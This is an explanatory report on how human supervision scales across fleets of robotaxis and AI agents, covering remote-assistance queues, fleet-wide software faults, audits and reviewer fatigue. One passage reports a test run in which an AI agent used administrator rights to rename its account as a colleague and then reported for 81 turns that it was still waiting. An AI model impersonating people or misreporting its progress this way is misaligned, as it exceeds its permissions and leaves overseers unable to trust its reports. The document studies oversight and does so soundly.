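The fleets in the pooling example had enough supervisors to serve at least 99% of requests that arrived independently. Suppose something makes 5% of the agents in each fleet send a request at the same moment.

| Agents | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisors | 5 | 18 | 117 |
| Supervisors free at an average moment | 4 | 8 | 18 |
| Requests when 5% of agents ask at once | 5 | 50 | 500 |
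| Requests per free supervisor | 1.25 | 6 | 28 |
| Supervisors needed to answer all of them at once | 6 | 60 | 600 |

The surge barely affects the smallest fleet. One request has to wait, and with a handling time of 30 seconds, one of the five supervisors will be free in about six seconds. In the largest fleet, 482 requests have to wait, because pooling removed the idle staff who could have answered them. To answer the whole surge at once, an organisation needs about one supervisor for every 17 agents, whatever the size of the fleet, so pooling saves no staff.

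How long the agents wait depends on the handling time, h. Let M be the number of requests in the surge, f the number of free supervisors, k the total number of supervisors and a the ordinary offered load. In a period of length h, the supervisors finish k requests while a new ordinary ones arrive. If they answer requests in order of arrival, then roughly

longest wait = h(M − f)/k

time until the backlog is gone = h(M − f)/(k − a)

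For the fleet of 10,000, M = 500, f = 18, k = 117 and a = 100. The longest wait is therefore about four handling times, and the backlog lasts about 28. The next table assumes that agents still need a supervisor 1% of the time on an ordinary day, so requests that take longer to handle are less frequent.

| Handling time | Longest wait | Time until the backlog is gone |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 2 minutes | 14 minutes |
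| 2 minutes | 8 minutes | 57 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 21 minutes | 2 hours 22 minutes |

The backlog lasts much longer than the longest wait because ordinary requests keep arriving, leaving only 17 supervisors' worth of capacity to reduce the queue. If the emergency also makes every request harder to judge, so that each takes 36 seconds instead of 30, ordinary requests alone would need 120 supervisors instead of 100. The team has only 117, so the backlog would grow.

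Requests in San Francisco also kept coming after the first burst, because a car that got an answer at one dark signal could soon reach another and send a new request. Such a queue is eventually limited because a waiting car can't reach the next intersection, but that car also holds up the traffic behind it.

### Cars that blocked one another

These formulas still treat each request as a separate job, which can be wrong when agents share a road. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, a commentary for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Smith noted that some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others. He suggested that staff might have to free particular cars first, or several together, which would be difficult for a system that treats each car as independent.

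Suppose a supervisor confirms that a car may cross, but another Waymo car is blocking it. The answer doesn't get any car moving, and the blocked car may need to ask again once the road clears. If half of all answers are wasted this way, each car that gets moving takes twice as much staff time. A better system would first answer the car that is holding up the most others, even if its request came in late.

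Smith is speculating about this, and he also suggests that communications may have failed or that the cars may have rejected the advice they received. Remote staff can only advise a Waymo car, and its software may not follow their advice. Smith's suspicion about the ordering of requests got some support in March 2026, when Waymo said at a city hearing that it was creating a triage system to decide which operational problems to deal with first, according to a summary by the county transportation authority (SFCTA, 2026).

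### What would have helped, and at what cost

Waymo mainly chose to reduce the number of requests. It had introduced the confirmation checks early in its deployment, when the fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages. It now marks regions that have lost power so that cars there can cross dark signals with fewer checks. It also has an internal alert for sudden increases in these requests.

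In the example, if this remedy cuts the share of the 10,000 agents that request help at once from 5% to 1%, the longest wait falls from two minutes to about 20 seconds and the backlog clears in under two and a half minutes. But people no longer check some of the crossings the software was unsure about. Police directed traffic by hand at some dark intersections that day, and a car that treats one of these as a four-way stop may ignore the officer. If the new rule is too permissive, every car in the marked region will make the same mistake without requesting help.

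The company could also have cars pull over before sending the request, or leave the intersection and wait beside the road. This is the only one of these remedies that would work if the connection failed completely. Smith relates it to the industry's classification of automated driving, in which a "level 4" car must be able to reach a reasonably safe state without a person's help. He says a car that simply pauses in a lane where a human driver would not is arguably only level 3, the class that still relies on a person as a fallback.

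But to pull over, the car has to find space on a crowded street and make the manoeuvre without the advice it was waiting for. Hundreds of parked cars might still take up kerb space that ambulances and buses need. If the car instead proceeds after a set wait, it clears the road but goes ahead unsupervised in the cases where it was least certain.

Koopman's remedy is to withdraw the fleet early. Waymo suspended service almost five hours after the power cut began and nearly an hour after requests surged. According to The Voice of San Francisco, the company's reasons for the delay included its protocol of letting passengers finish their trips and the utility's overly optimistic estimates of when power would return. The mayor had also asked Waymo's chief executive to get the cars off the road, so it isn't clear how much of the decision was the company's own.

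Withdrawing the fleet earlier would have stranded some people who had few alternatives, because the outage also disrupted trains and trams. It also isn't obvious what should have triggered a withdrawal. A car blocked the fire crew at 2:20 p.m., but the city had six reports about driverless cars even on the ordinary Saturday before, so a rule that withdrew the fleet after the first obstruction would often shut down the service. A sharp rise in requests is a better trigger, but it leaves little time, because the cars must still cross the same dark intersections to reach their depots, which may have no power.

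The last possibility is to keep reserve staff. Answering the example's surge immediately would take 600 supervisors instead of 117. If agents can wait up to a minute and a request takes 30 seconds, 200 are enough, but half of them would be idle on an ordinary day. If a request takes two minutes, the same one-minute limit would require 400. On-call workers are cheaper and would help in an outage lasting hours, though probably not in the first 15 minutes.

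One reserve can serve several cities, because a power cut in San Francisco does not make one in Phoenix more likely. This is pooling again, with cities instead of cars as the independent units. But Waymo operated in only a few cities, and about 1,000 of the more than 2,500 cars in its fleet at the time were in San Francisco, so the reserve would still have to be large. Even a reserve that large would be too small if a software update caused trouble in every city at once.

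### What Waymo disclosed and what regulators required

In February 2026, Waymo told Senator Edward Markey, who had asked about its remote workers, that about 70 were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the same figures, which work out to about one person for every 43 cars. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that about half of the workers were in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines. They respond to requests rather than watching cars continuously.

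The 70 include a US team that deals with collisions and emergency services. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that some US staff could also remotely prompt a stopped car to move out of a traffic lane at 2 miles an hour, but had never done so outside training. So the company evidently did not use this tool during the power cut.

The staffing ratio alone isn't enough to work out how much spare capacity Waymo has. With 70 people for 3,000 cars, each car can use at most 2.3% of one person's time on average, but the actual share could be far lower, depending on how often cars make requests. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, reports that all seven companies the office asked, including Waymo, refused to disclose how often this happens. The report also found no federal standards for remote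 assistance, and Markey asked the federal road-safety regulator to investigate.

Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo withheld the number of stops from California's regulators at a January hearing, calling it a trade secret. The company released the number three weeks later. At the city's hearing in March, Waymo's representatives declined to say how long stopped cars had obstructed traffic or when the company would have more capacity to respond. One said Waymo could add remote staff as demand rose, but the company gave no figures for its surge staffing.

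The state's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted new rules in April. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists the main requirements:

- Companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds.
- When local officials close off an emergency zone electronically, companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes.
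- Remote staff must meet standards for training and qualifications.
- Companies must report when their cars become immobilised, and the department can limit the size of a fleet if public safety requires it.

The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* (2026). They were not simply a response to the power cut. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) shows that the department published a first draft in April 2025, and a 2024 state law already required the 30-second response.

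These rules cover the hotline and leaving an emergency zone, but the department's list includes no minimum number of remote staff per car and no limit on how long a car may wait for an answer. A company could meet the 30-second rule by hiring more people to answer the phone and still have hundreds of cars waiting for confirmation. The two-minute rule goes further, because a car that can't move until somebody answers may not leave the zone in time. To comply during a surge, a company needs either enough remote staff or cars that can get out of the way without their help.

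San Francisco had asked for measures that came closer to addressing the problem in the table. It wanted companies to rehearse emergency plans with the city and to scale those plans to their fleets because, it said, "systemic risk increases as vehicle volume increases". Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road-safety regulator, made a similar proposal in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. Companies would have to show they could handle large-scale failures before their fleets grew past a certain size. The department could set such a condition through its power to limit fleets, but that power doesn't itself impose one.

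### Other mass stoppages in 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in Wuhan. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global (2026), and attributed the stoppage to a suspected system failure. The cars did not pull over, and The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) describes some standing in the middle lanes of ring roads with traffic passing on both sides. Gioino (2026) reported that passengers were stuck for up to two hours. Police recorded no injuries, but Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (2026) mentions videos of other vehicles hitting stopped cars from behind.

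Baidu had over 1,000 cars in Wuhan, so around a tenth of its local fleet may have stopped at once. ForkLog (2026) reports that one passenger needed half an hour to reach customer support, which suggests a backlog like the one in San Francisco. But the San Francisco cars needed advice because the streets had changed, while in Wuhan, if the police were right, the company's own system failed. In that case, extra remote staff might have been able to reassure passengers without being able to move any cars.

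A staffing rule guarantees little if the cars no longer respond, even at the ratio China once required. Human Progress (2026) reports that Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three cars, far more operators per car than Waymo has, and have since relaxed the rule. After the Wuhan stoppage, the authorities turned to permits instead. Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026) reports that they suspended new licences for level 4 cars and told local governments to tighten safety reviews. The suspension also applied to Baidu's competitors, whose cars had not been part of the stoppage.

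San Francisco had another stoppage on 4 July 2026. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that Waymo cars idled in holiday gridlock until their batteries ran out, and then blocked traffic for hours. Batteries normally run down at different times, so a small crew can look after many cars. In a traffic jam they drain together, and the dead cars lengthen the jam that is draining the others. Remote staff can't fix this by answering faster, because someone has to get through the traffic to move each car.

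## A shared fault and a shared repair: Waymo cars and stopped school buses

A second argument for large fleets is that one update can repair every car, because they all run the same software. A large fleet soon runs into even a rare fault, and once the company has corrected it, no car should repeat it, whereas human drivers have to learn one at a time. In 2025, Waymo tried such a repair after its cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off, which every US state prohibits. The company found a cause and updated over 3,000 cars in less than two weeks, but the violations continued.

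### What a larger fleet gains and loses

Suppose a fault causes errors at a rate q of one in 100,000 encounters with some situation, and the company needs R = 30 days to repair it after the first error. With n encounters a day, the first error comes after 1/(qn) days on average, and about qnR more follow before the repair is ready.

| Encounters a day | 1,000 | 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to the first error | 100 days | 2 days |
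| Further errors expected during the repair | 0.3 | 15 |
| Errors expected in total | 1.3 | 16 |

The company with more traffic learns of the fault 98 days sooner but has 12 times as many errors. Until the repair, each encounter carries the same risk in both fleets.

The larger fleet has fewer errors than 50 small companies with the same total traffic would. Suppose each small company has 1,000 encounters a day, runs the same faulty software and discovers the fault on its own. Together they have about 65 errors, compared with 16 for the single company. But they could match the single company by telling one another about errors, since the first error among them would also come after about two days. A reporting rule could provide this benefit without one huge fleet.

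The example also assumes that someone recognises the first error. If people notice only one error in ten, a company of any size has ten errors on average before it starts work on the repair. The larger fleet reaches ten errors in 20 days, and the smaller one in almost three years.

### How the fault came to light

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to an interaction between an old feature and a new software release. The cars had long had a feature that kept them from obstructing "priority vehicles", including school buses. It caused no such fault until a release dated 20 August 2025, which Waymo had deployed broadly by mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car that was correctly waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on to clear the path.

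The first known case came on 22 September, within about a week of the broad deployment, as one would expect from the argument for scale. Waymo's monitoring detected a car that slowed to 5 miles an hour for a bus and then continued too early, but the company only later connected this event with the fault. The same day in Atlanta, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus, then drove around its front and along its side, near children who were getting off.

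A news report about the Atlanta case led the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, to open an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists only that one incident. But partly because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, the agency concluded that similar incidents had probably happened before.

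Waymo cars had also passed stopped school buses in Austin, Texas, and some of the violations were already on video. School buses there carry cameras that record vehicles passing an extended stop arm, and the school district mails a ticket to the registered owner. Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* reports that the district's bus drivers had not mentioned any Waymo cars. The district reviewed its footage because of the Atlanta case. *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, also from Fox 7 Austin, reports that the district found 19 violations between 19 August and 14 November. That is about 1.5 a week.

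Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the district's police, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that Waymo must have known what its cars were doing, because it had paid every ticket on time. He said human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, but "the Waymos were not learning". A ticket doesn't affect how a Waymo car drives until an engineer changes the software. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, while investigating an increase in such events. Every car had the correction eight weeks after the first known case.

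### What the update repaired

On 30 October, a Waymo safety committee decided to release the correction without waiting for the next regular update. The company distributed it in stages from 5 to 17 November, and on 10 December it filed a recall with NHTSA for 3,067 cars. Waymo owned all the cars and had already updated them, so the recall mainly documented a completed repair. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's safety chief, said in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) that the updates had made the cars better than human drivers in this situation.

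The school district disagreed. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter to Waymo dated 20 November, says that five violations happened after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place. In one of them, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. But all 19 violations in the letter happened by 14 November, three days before Waymo finished updating the fleet. The cars in those five cases may still have had the old software, so the violations don't show that the repair failed.

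Later violations are better evidence. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports a 20th citation by 1 December. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports a count of at least two dozen by 23 January. Talk1370 (2026) reports another violation on 25 March.

The update probably helped. About five violations occurred in the ten weeks after 14 November. Allowing for holidays, perhaps seven of those weeks were school weeks, and at the earlier rate there would have been ten or eleven violations in that time. The rate may therefore have fallen by about half, though the numbers are small.

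The remaining violations probably had other causes, and an update can remove a cause from every car only if engineers have found it. Waymo attributes only 12 citations to the fault, all from 25 September or later, which leaves at least seven of the district's 19 violations unexplained. The district's count begins in August, weeks before the faulty release had reached most cars. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025.

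### What investigators found in 2026

In one of the later violations, the car stopped correctly but drove on after a remote worker gave it a wrong answer. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends safety measures, published its preliminary findings in March. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car in Austin that was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus on the morning of 12 January. The car sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms while students were boarding. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there were no crashes.

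The pooling formula would count this as a served request because it assumes the answer is right. A software update can't correct the worker's judgment, so Waymo has to train its remote staff or program the cars to wait for a school bus whatever the staff advise.

Six weeks earlier, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA had asked Waymo when remote staff may let a car pass a stopped school bus and how often each car had encountered one. The number of encounters matters for Peña's comparison with human drivers. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* reports that the Austin district had mailed more than 6,700 school-bus tickets since August, so Waymo accounted for about 0.3% of them. Whether that is good depends on Waymo's share of the traffic around school buses, but the company has said only that its cars handle "thousands" of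 such encounters a week nationwide.

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a further inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the repair was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the agency found most incidents happened after November 2025. In Austin, most happened before then, so NHTSA is evidently counting a different set of incidents, perhaps from more cities. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected its final report to take 12 to 24 months.

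### Restricting the service during a repair

The 15 further errors in the example happen because the fleet keeps driving as before. A company can avoid most of them, however large its fleet, by keeping its cars out of the situation until the repair is ready. In its November letter, the Austin district asked Waymo to do this by staying off the roads from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., when the district's buses were running. Four days later, NHTSA asked Waymo whether it would comply (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). According to the district, Waymo refused.

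Granting the request would have reduced Waymo's service by about eight hours a day, including both rush hours. A narrower rule, such as avoiding bus routes when children were boarding, might have been enough.

Waymo has accepted restrictions for other faults. Because its software could drive cars into standing water on faster roads, the company tightened its weather limits across the affected fleet while it worked on a full repair, according to a recall notice from NHTSA (2026). In November 2026 it stopped driving on US freeways. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that California had just barred Waymo's cars from freeways because several had entered active construction zones. A company can impose such a limit on every car at once, which is an advantage over human drivers, but it has to be willing to lose business.

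### How many records to audit

An organisation doesn't have to wait for a news report to discover a fault, because it can audit a random sample of its own records. If a failure occurs at rate q, the chance that m random records contain no example of it is

(1 − q)ᵐ ≈ e^(−qm)

The chance of missing the failure falls to 5% when qm is about 3, so a random sample of about 3/q records has a 95% chance of including the failure at least once. That means sampling about 300 records for a failure that occurs in 1% of them, and about 3,000 for one that occurs in one record in 1,000.

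Since the sample need not grow with the fleet, larger fleets need much less auditing per agent. To find the one-in-1,000 failure, an organisation has to read 30 records per agent if it has 100 agents, but only about one record for every three agents if it has 10,000.

The saving depends on setting the target as a rate. If an organisation instead wants to find any fault that causes at least one failure a day, the target gets stricter as the fleet grows. With 1,000 encounters a day, the target is one failure in 1,000, and the audit requires 3,000 records. With 50,000 encounters a day, it is one in 50,000 and the audit requires 150,000 records, so the effort per agent stays the same.

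Auditors can use a smaller sample if they know which situations to check. Suppose a car meets a stopped school bus on one trip in 100 and handles one in 1,000 of those encounters badly. An audit of random trips would need 300,000 trips, but an audit of random bus encounters would need only 3,000 encounters. Austin's cameras similarly record only what happens around a stopped bus. If reviewers overlook half the failures they see, as the worker in Michigan overlooked the bus's signals, the audit has to be twice as large.

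Under the same rule, if m random records contain no failures, the failure rate is probably below 3/m. Austin's schools were open for roughly 20 weeks between late March and early November 2026. If Waymo really received no citations there in that time, its citation rate was probably below one every seven weeks, compared with 1.5 a week the previous autumn. That is good evidence of improvement in Austin, but weaker evidence of improvement in cities where buses have no cameras.

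### Faults that need a condition

The 3/q rule fails for a fault that appears only under a condition the fleet hasn't met yet. Let c be the share of encounters in which the condition holds and f the chance of failure when it does. The failure rate in the records is then q = cf. If the condition has never occurred, c is zero and so is q, even if f is 100%.

Suppose every car in a fleet would fail at a dark traffic signal, but the city has not had a power cut since the fleet arrived. An auditor who reads a million random records finds no failures and concludes that the failure rate is probably below three in a million. This is correct while the power is on, but in a power cut every car that reaches a dark signal will fail. Reading every record would not have helped, because none of them came from a power cut.

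The school calendar may have had this effect on Waymo. Its faulty release was dated 20 August, one day after Austin's schools reopened. If the company tested the new prediction method on public roads during the summer, its cars would have met few school buses.

An organisation has to create the condition itself, in simulation or on a test site, to find such faults. Waymo and the Austin district did something like this in December. According to School Transportation News, the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses for four hours, and Waymo brought two cars. A district official said two or three more violations happened afterwards.

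The session may have been mainly for collecting data, and it was too small to verify a repair. If each car had approached a bus once a minute, there would have been 480 approaches. Even if all of them had gone well, the true failure rate could still have been as high as 0.6%. A parking lot also lacks the surrounding traffic that affects how a car predicts other vehicles' movements.

### When an update breaks the fleet

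The channel that carries a repair to every agent can carry a new fault just as quickly. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to computers running its software. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows machines crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed machines could not start up properly to receive the correction, so people had to repair them by hand. The company found that the underlying defect had been in the software for months, but earlier updates had not contained the input that triggered it.

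CrowdStrike had sent that type of update to all its customers at once, but later began releasing it in stages. In a staged release, a small part of the fleet gets the new version first, and the rest get it only if nothing goes wrong. If an update disables every agent that receives it, sending it first to 1% of a fleet of 10,000 limits the loss to 100 agents.

Staged release works less well for rare faults because the first stage is a small sample. The next table applies the 3/q rule to a fleet with 50,000 encounters a day.

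| The fault causes an error once in | Encounters needed for a 95% chance of seeing it | Time needed with 1% of the fleet | Time needed with the whole fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 encounters | 300 | 14 hours | 9 minutes |
| 10,000 encounters | 30,000 | 60 days | 14 hours |
| 100,000 encounters | 300,000 | 600 days | 6 days |

Staging can prevent a disaster like CrowdStrike's, but no company will keep a new version in its first stage for 600 days, so a fault as rare as the one in the opening example will usually reach the whole fleet. The faulty Waymo release was broadly deployed about four weeks after its August date, and Waymo's first known case came only after that. The choice of agents for the first stage also matters, because cars that all drive in one city may never meet the condition that causes trouble in another.

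Staging also delays repairs. If Waymo updated an equal number of cars on each of the 12 days from 5 to 17 November, the average car kept the old fault for another six days. In the example with 50,000 encounters a day, a six-day delay leads to about three more errors. Sending the repair to every car on the first day would avoid those errors, but it would also spread any new defect in the repair to the whole fleet at once.

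## Office and coding agents: errors that reach no supervisor

The main example in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) is a published test run in a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It had administrator rights in the company chat and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to somebody else and reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply. The agent never flagged a problem, so a supervisor who checked only when agents asked for help would have had no reason to look.

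The pooling argument assumes that an agent in difficulty sends a request and that the person who answers it judges well. Office and coding agents rarely have an outside trigger like the one for merging cars. They usually send a request because they are uncertain or because of a permission prompt, a rule that makes the agent stop and ask before certain actions.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, considers it an important safety mechanism to train models to recognise their uncertainty and ask for confirmation. But Reid and colleagues list misstated confidence as a common fault of language models. Wang and colleagues found that something flagged a problem in only 31% of 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, and no response removed the error. In 72% of the runs, the record contained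 evidence against the error before the run failed, but in most of those runs no agent acted on it.

These percentages probably make agents look worse than they are, because the sample includes only failed runs and so leaves out any in which a warning led to a successful repair. The annotator was a language model, Claude, which rated its confidence as high for only 38 of its 96 records.

### How well confidence works as a trigger

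In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how much human review an agent needs if its stated confidence decides which cases a person sees. They used 750 audits of patient records. In one type of audit, the agent has to determine whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It must find the right blood tests, apply the clinical standard and answer yes, no, indeterminate because data are missing, or indeterminate because the case is medically ambiguous. It also states its confidence as a percentage.

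The oversight policy is a single threshold. If the agent's confidence reaches it, the organisation accepts the answer, and otherwise a person reviews the case. Let c be the share of cases accepted without review, a the share of those that are right, and h the share of reviewed cases that end up right. The reliability of the agent and reviewers together is then

R = c·a + (1 − c)·h

No clinicians reviewed the cases. Chatrath and colleagues instead assumed that h is 90%, so no policy in the study can exceed 90%. For each of 16 systems, they used half the cases to find the threshold that required the least review while beating the target by at least five percentage points. They then applied that threshold unchanged to the other 375 cases. A system qualified for the 76% target if the lower end of the uncertainty range for its reliability on those cases was above 76%.

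| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers without any review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Right answers in the half of cases with the highest confidence | 79.2% | 83.7% |
| Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 60% | 68% |
| Cases a person must review | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Estimated reliability with review | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| Lowest h at which the system still qualifies | 80.5% | 67.7% |

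The two systems are wrong about equally often, but Sonnet 5 is more likely to report low confidence when it is wrong, so a confidence threshold catches more of its errors per case sent to a person. The published figures imply that about 43 of Sonnet 5's 375 answers were wrong and went unreviewed, compared with about 50 of GPT-5.4's. If both systems were as accurate on these cases as on the first half, the thresholds sent roughly 58% of Sonnet 5's errors and 51% of GPT-5.4's to a person. Picking the same number of cases at random would have sent 30% and 39% of the errors, so GPT-5.4's confidence was only modestly better than random selection at finding its errors.

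The direction of the gap in review is more reliable than its size, because an organisation can only set the threshold at confidence levels that the agent states. Two other systems, Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3, had identical accuracy, and Qwen's confidence was the better guide. Yet 61.9% of Qwen's cases needed review, compared with 33.9% of MiniMax's, because the nearest threshold available for Qwen was much stricter than necessary. Gemini-3.1-Pro stated only five confidence levels and could meet the target only if a person reviewed everything.

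Across the 16 systems, accuracy was almost unrelated to how well a system's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones. An organisation therefore can't tell from an agent's benchmark score how many reviewers it will need.

### Errors that more reviewers can't catch

Suppose a fleet takes 1,000 actions an hour, 20 of them are errors, and the agents flag 70% of those errors. Reviewers see 14 errors an hour and never see the other six. Hiring more reviewers shortens the wait for flagged errors but doesn't catch the unflagged ones. If the fleet grows tenfold at the same rates, 60 errors an hour go unseen. The pooling formula covers only requests, so it leaves these errors out.

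The 70% is an average over many kinds of error. Copies of one model share blind spots, so an unfamiliar type of invoice might cause 100 errors in an hour without a single flag. The San Francisco power cut produced a surge of requests that alerted Waymo, but these invoice errors would leave the queue looking the same as on any other day.

A random audit can still find such errors, but if six of the 986 unflagged actions in an hour are wrong, auditors need to read about 500 unflagged actions for a 95% chance of including at least one error, and they still have to recognise it. That is about half of what the fleet does in an hour, though auditors can spread the reading over a week.

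### Thirty-six people and a coding agent

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether people recognise an agent's errors when looking directly at its work. They gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills a coding agent and six short programming tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's first version was correct. In two, it failed the automatic checks and a comment explained the fault. In the other two, the code passed the checks but had a silent defect that broke a less obvious requirement or caused a failure in an unusual case. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functionality. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

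Participants missed the silent defect in 43 of the 71 usable results. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was nearly as high when they missed a defect as when they fixed one. An organisation therefore can't identify the reviews that missed defects by asking reviewers how confident they are.

Time spent on a task was a better guide to whether participants had fixed the silent defect. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it, although some of the extra time presumably went into the repair. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

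A visible failure made people more careful, but not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 that came after a visible failure and then one correct task. These numbers are small. The tasks also differed a lot in difficulty, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for that.

The overall 39% success rate won't carry over directly to a workplace. A third of the tasks had a silent defect, far more than a reviewer would normally see, and people probably look harder when errors are common. On the other hand, participants worked on unfamiliar code with little at stake. Each also supervised only one agent.

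### When reviewers miss flagged errors

The fleet example so far assumed that reviewers catch every error they see. If E is the number of errors, f the share that agents flag and r the share of flagged errors that reviewers catch, then

errors that get through = E(1 − f·r)

With 20 errors an hour, this gives:

| Reviewers catch | Agents flag 50% | Agents flag 70% | Agents flag 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
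| 100% | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| 90% | 11 | 7.4 | 3.8 |
| 70% | 13 | 10.2 | 7.4 |
| 40% | 16 | 14.4 | 12.8 |

If reviewers do about as well as the participants did with silent defects, they catch 40% of the errors flagged to them, so most errors get through even when the agents flag 90% of them. Better flagging helps little until reviewing improves.

Flagging more errors can make reviewers worse at catching them. Suppose the agents flag 70% of the 20 errors they make each hour, along with 49 of their 980 correct actions. Reviewers then see 63 flags an hour, 14 of them real errors. Lowering the threshold for flagging raises the share of errors flagged to 90%, but it also flags 196 correct actions, so reviewers see 214 flags an hour, 18 of them real errors. If the longer, duller queue reduces the share of flagged errors they catch from 90% to 70%, then 7.4 errors an hour get through, the same number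 as before, even though reviewers have more than three times as many flags to check.

A second reviewer helps less than one might expect, because people tend to miss the same errors. In the Python study, participants fixed 75% of the silent defects in the easiest task and 8% in the hardest. Suppose half of all flagged errors are as easy as the first and half as hard as the second. One reviewer catches about 42% of them. If two reviewers' misses were unrelated, the pair would catch 66%. But the second reviewer mostly catches easy errors that the first has already caught, so together they catch only 55%. The same correlation limits a fleet of identical agents.

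### Approval fatigue, automation bias and loss of skill

Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents weakens the abilities that supervision requires. They rely on other people's research, which supports some parts of the argument better than others.

Approval fatigue means approving by reflex after many prompts. Mitchell and colleagues cite an Anthropic engineering post, an unsigned online encyclopedia of coding patterns, a working paper on traps for AI agents, and a 2013 study of boredom among people who supervise several unmanned vehicles. They don't say how many prompts it takes to cause fatigue or how many errors people then miss. In *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) draw a parallel with cybersecurity, where they say analysts face thousands of alerts a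 day, many of them false, and routinely miss important ones. They also report that 71% of staff in security operations centres experience burnout. Pooled reviewers would probably be especially prone to fatigue because they have little idle time.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. It can affect people even when they are not tired. Mitchell and colleagues can draw on decades of research on this bias, including experiments in which people relied less on bad AI advice when the system made them think first. They also cite interviews with experienced developers, some of whom treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The Python participants had the same difficulty with code that passed its checks, even though the researchers had warned them about it.

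Loss of skill is slower. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation takes away the routine practice operators need for the rare times they have to take over. Mitchell and colleagues cite an observational study that raised concern that doctors who perform colonoscopies become less skilled at working unaided after they start using AI, though other changes could explain some of the decline. They also cite reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model, which is much weaker evidence about supervision.

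*(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) comes closer to the work of reviewing code. Among the 59 computer science students in the study, those who used a coding agent were productive but understood their code less well, which made it harder for them to extend later. The study shows that people can fail to understand particular code, rather than that they lose a skill they already had, but a reviewer who never understood the code is no better able to find a defect in it than one who has lost the skill.

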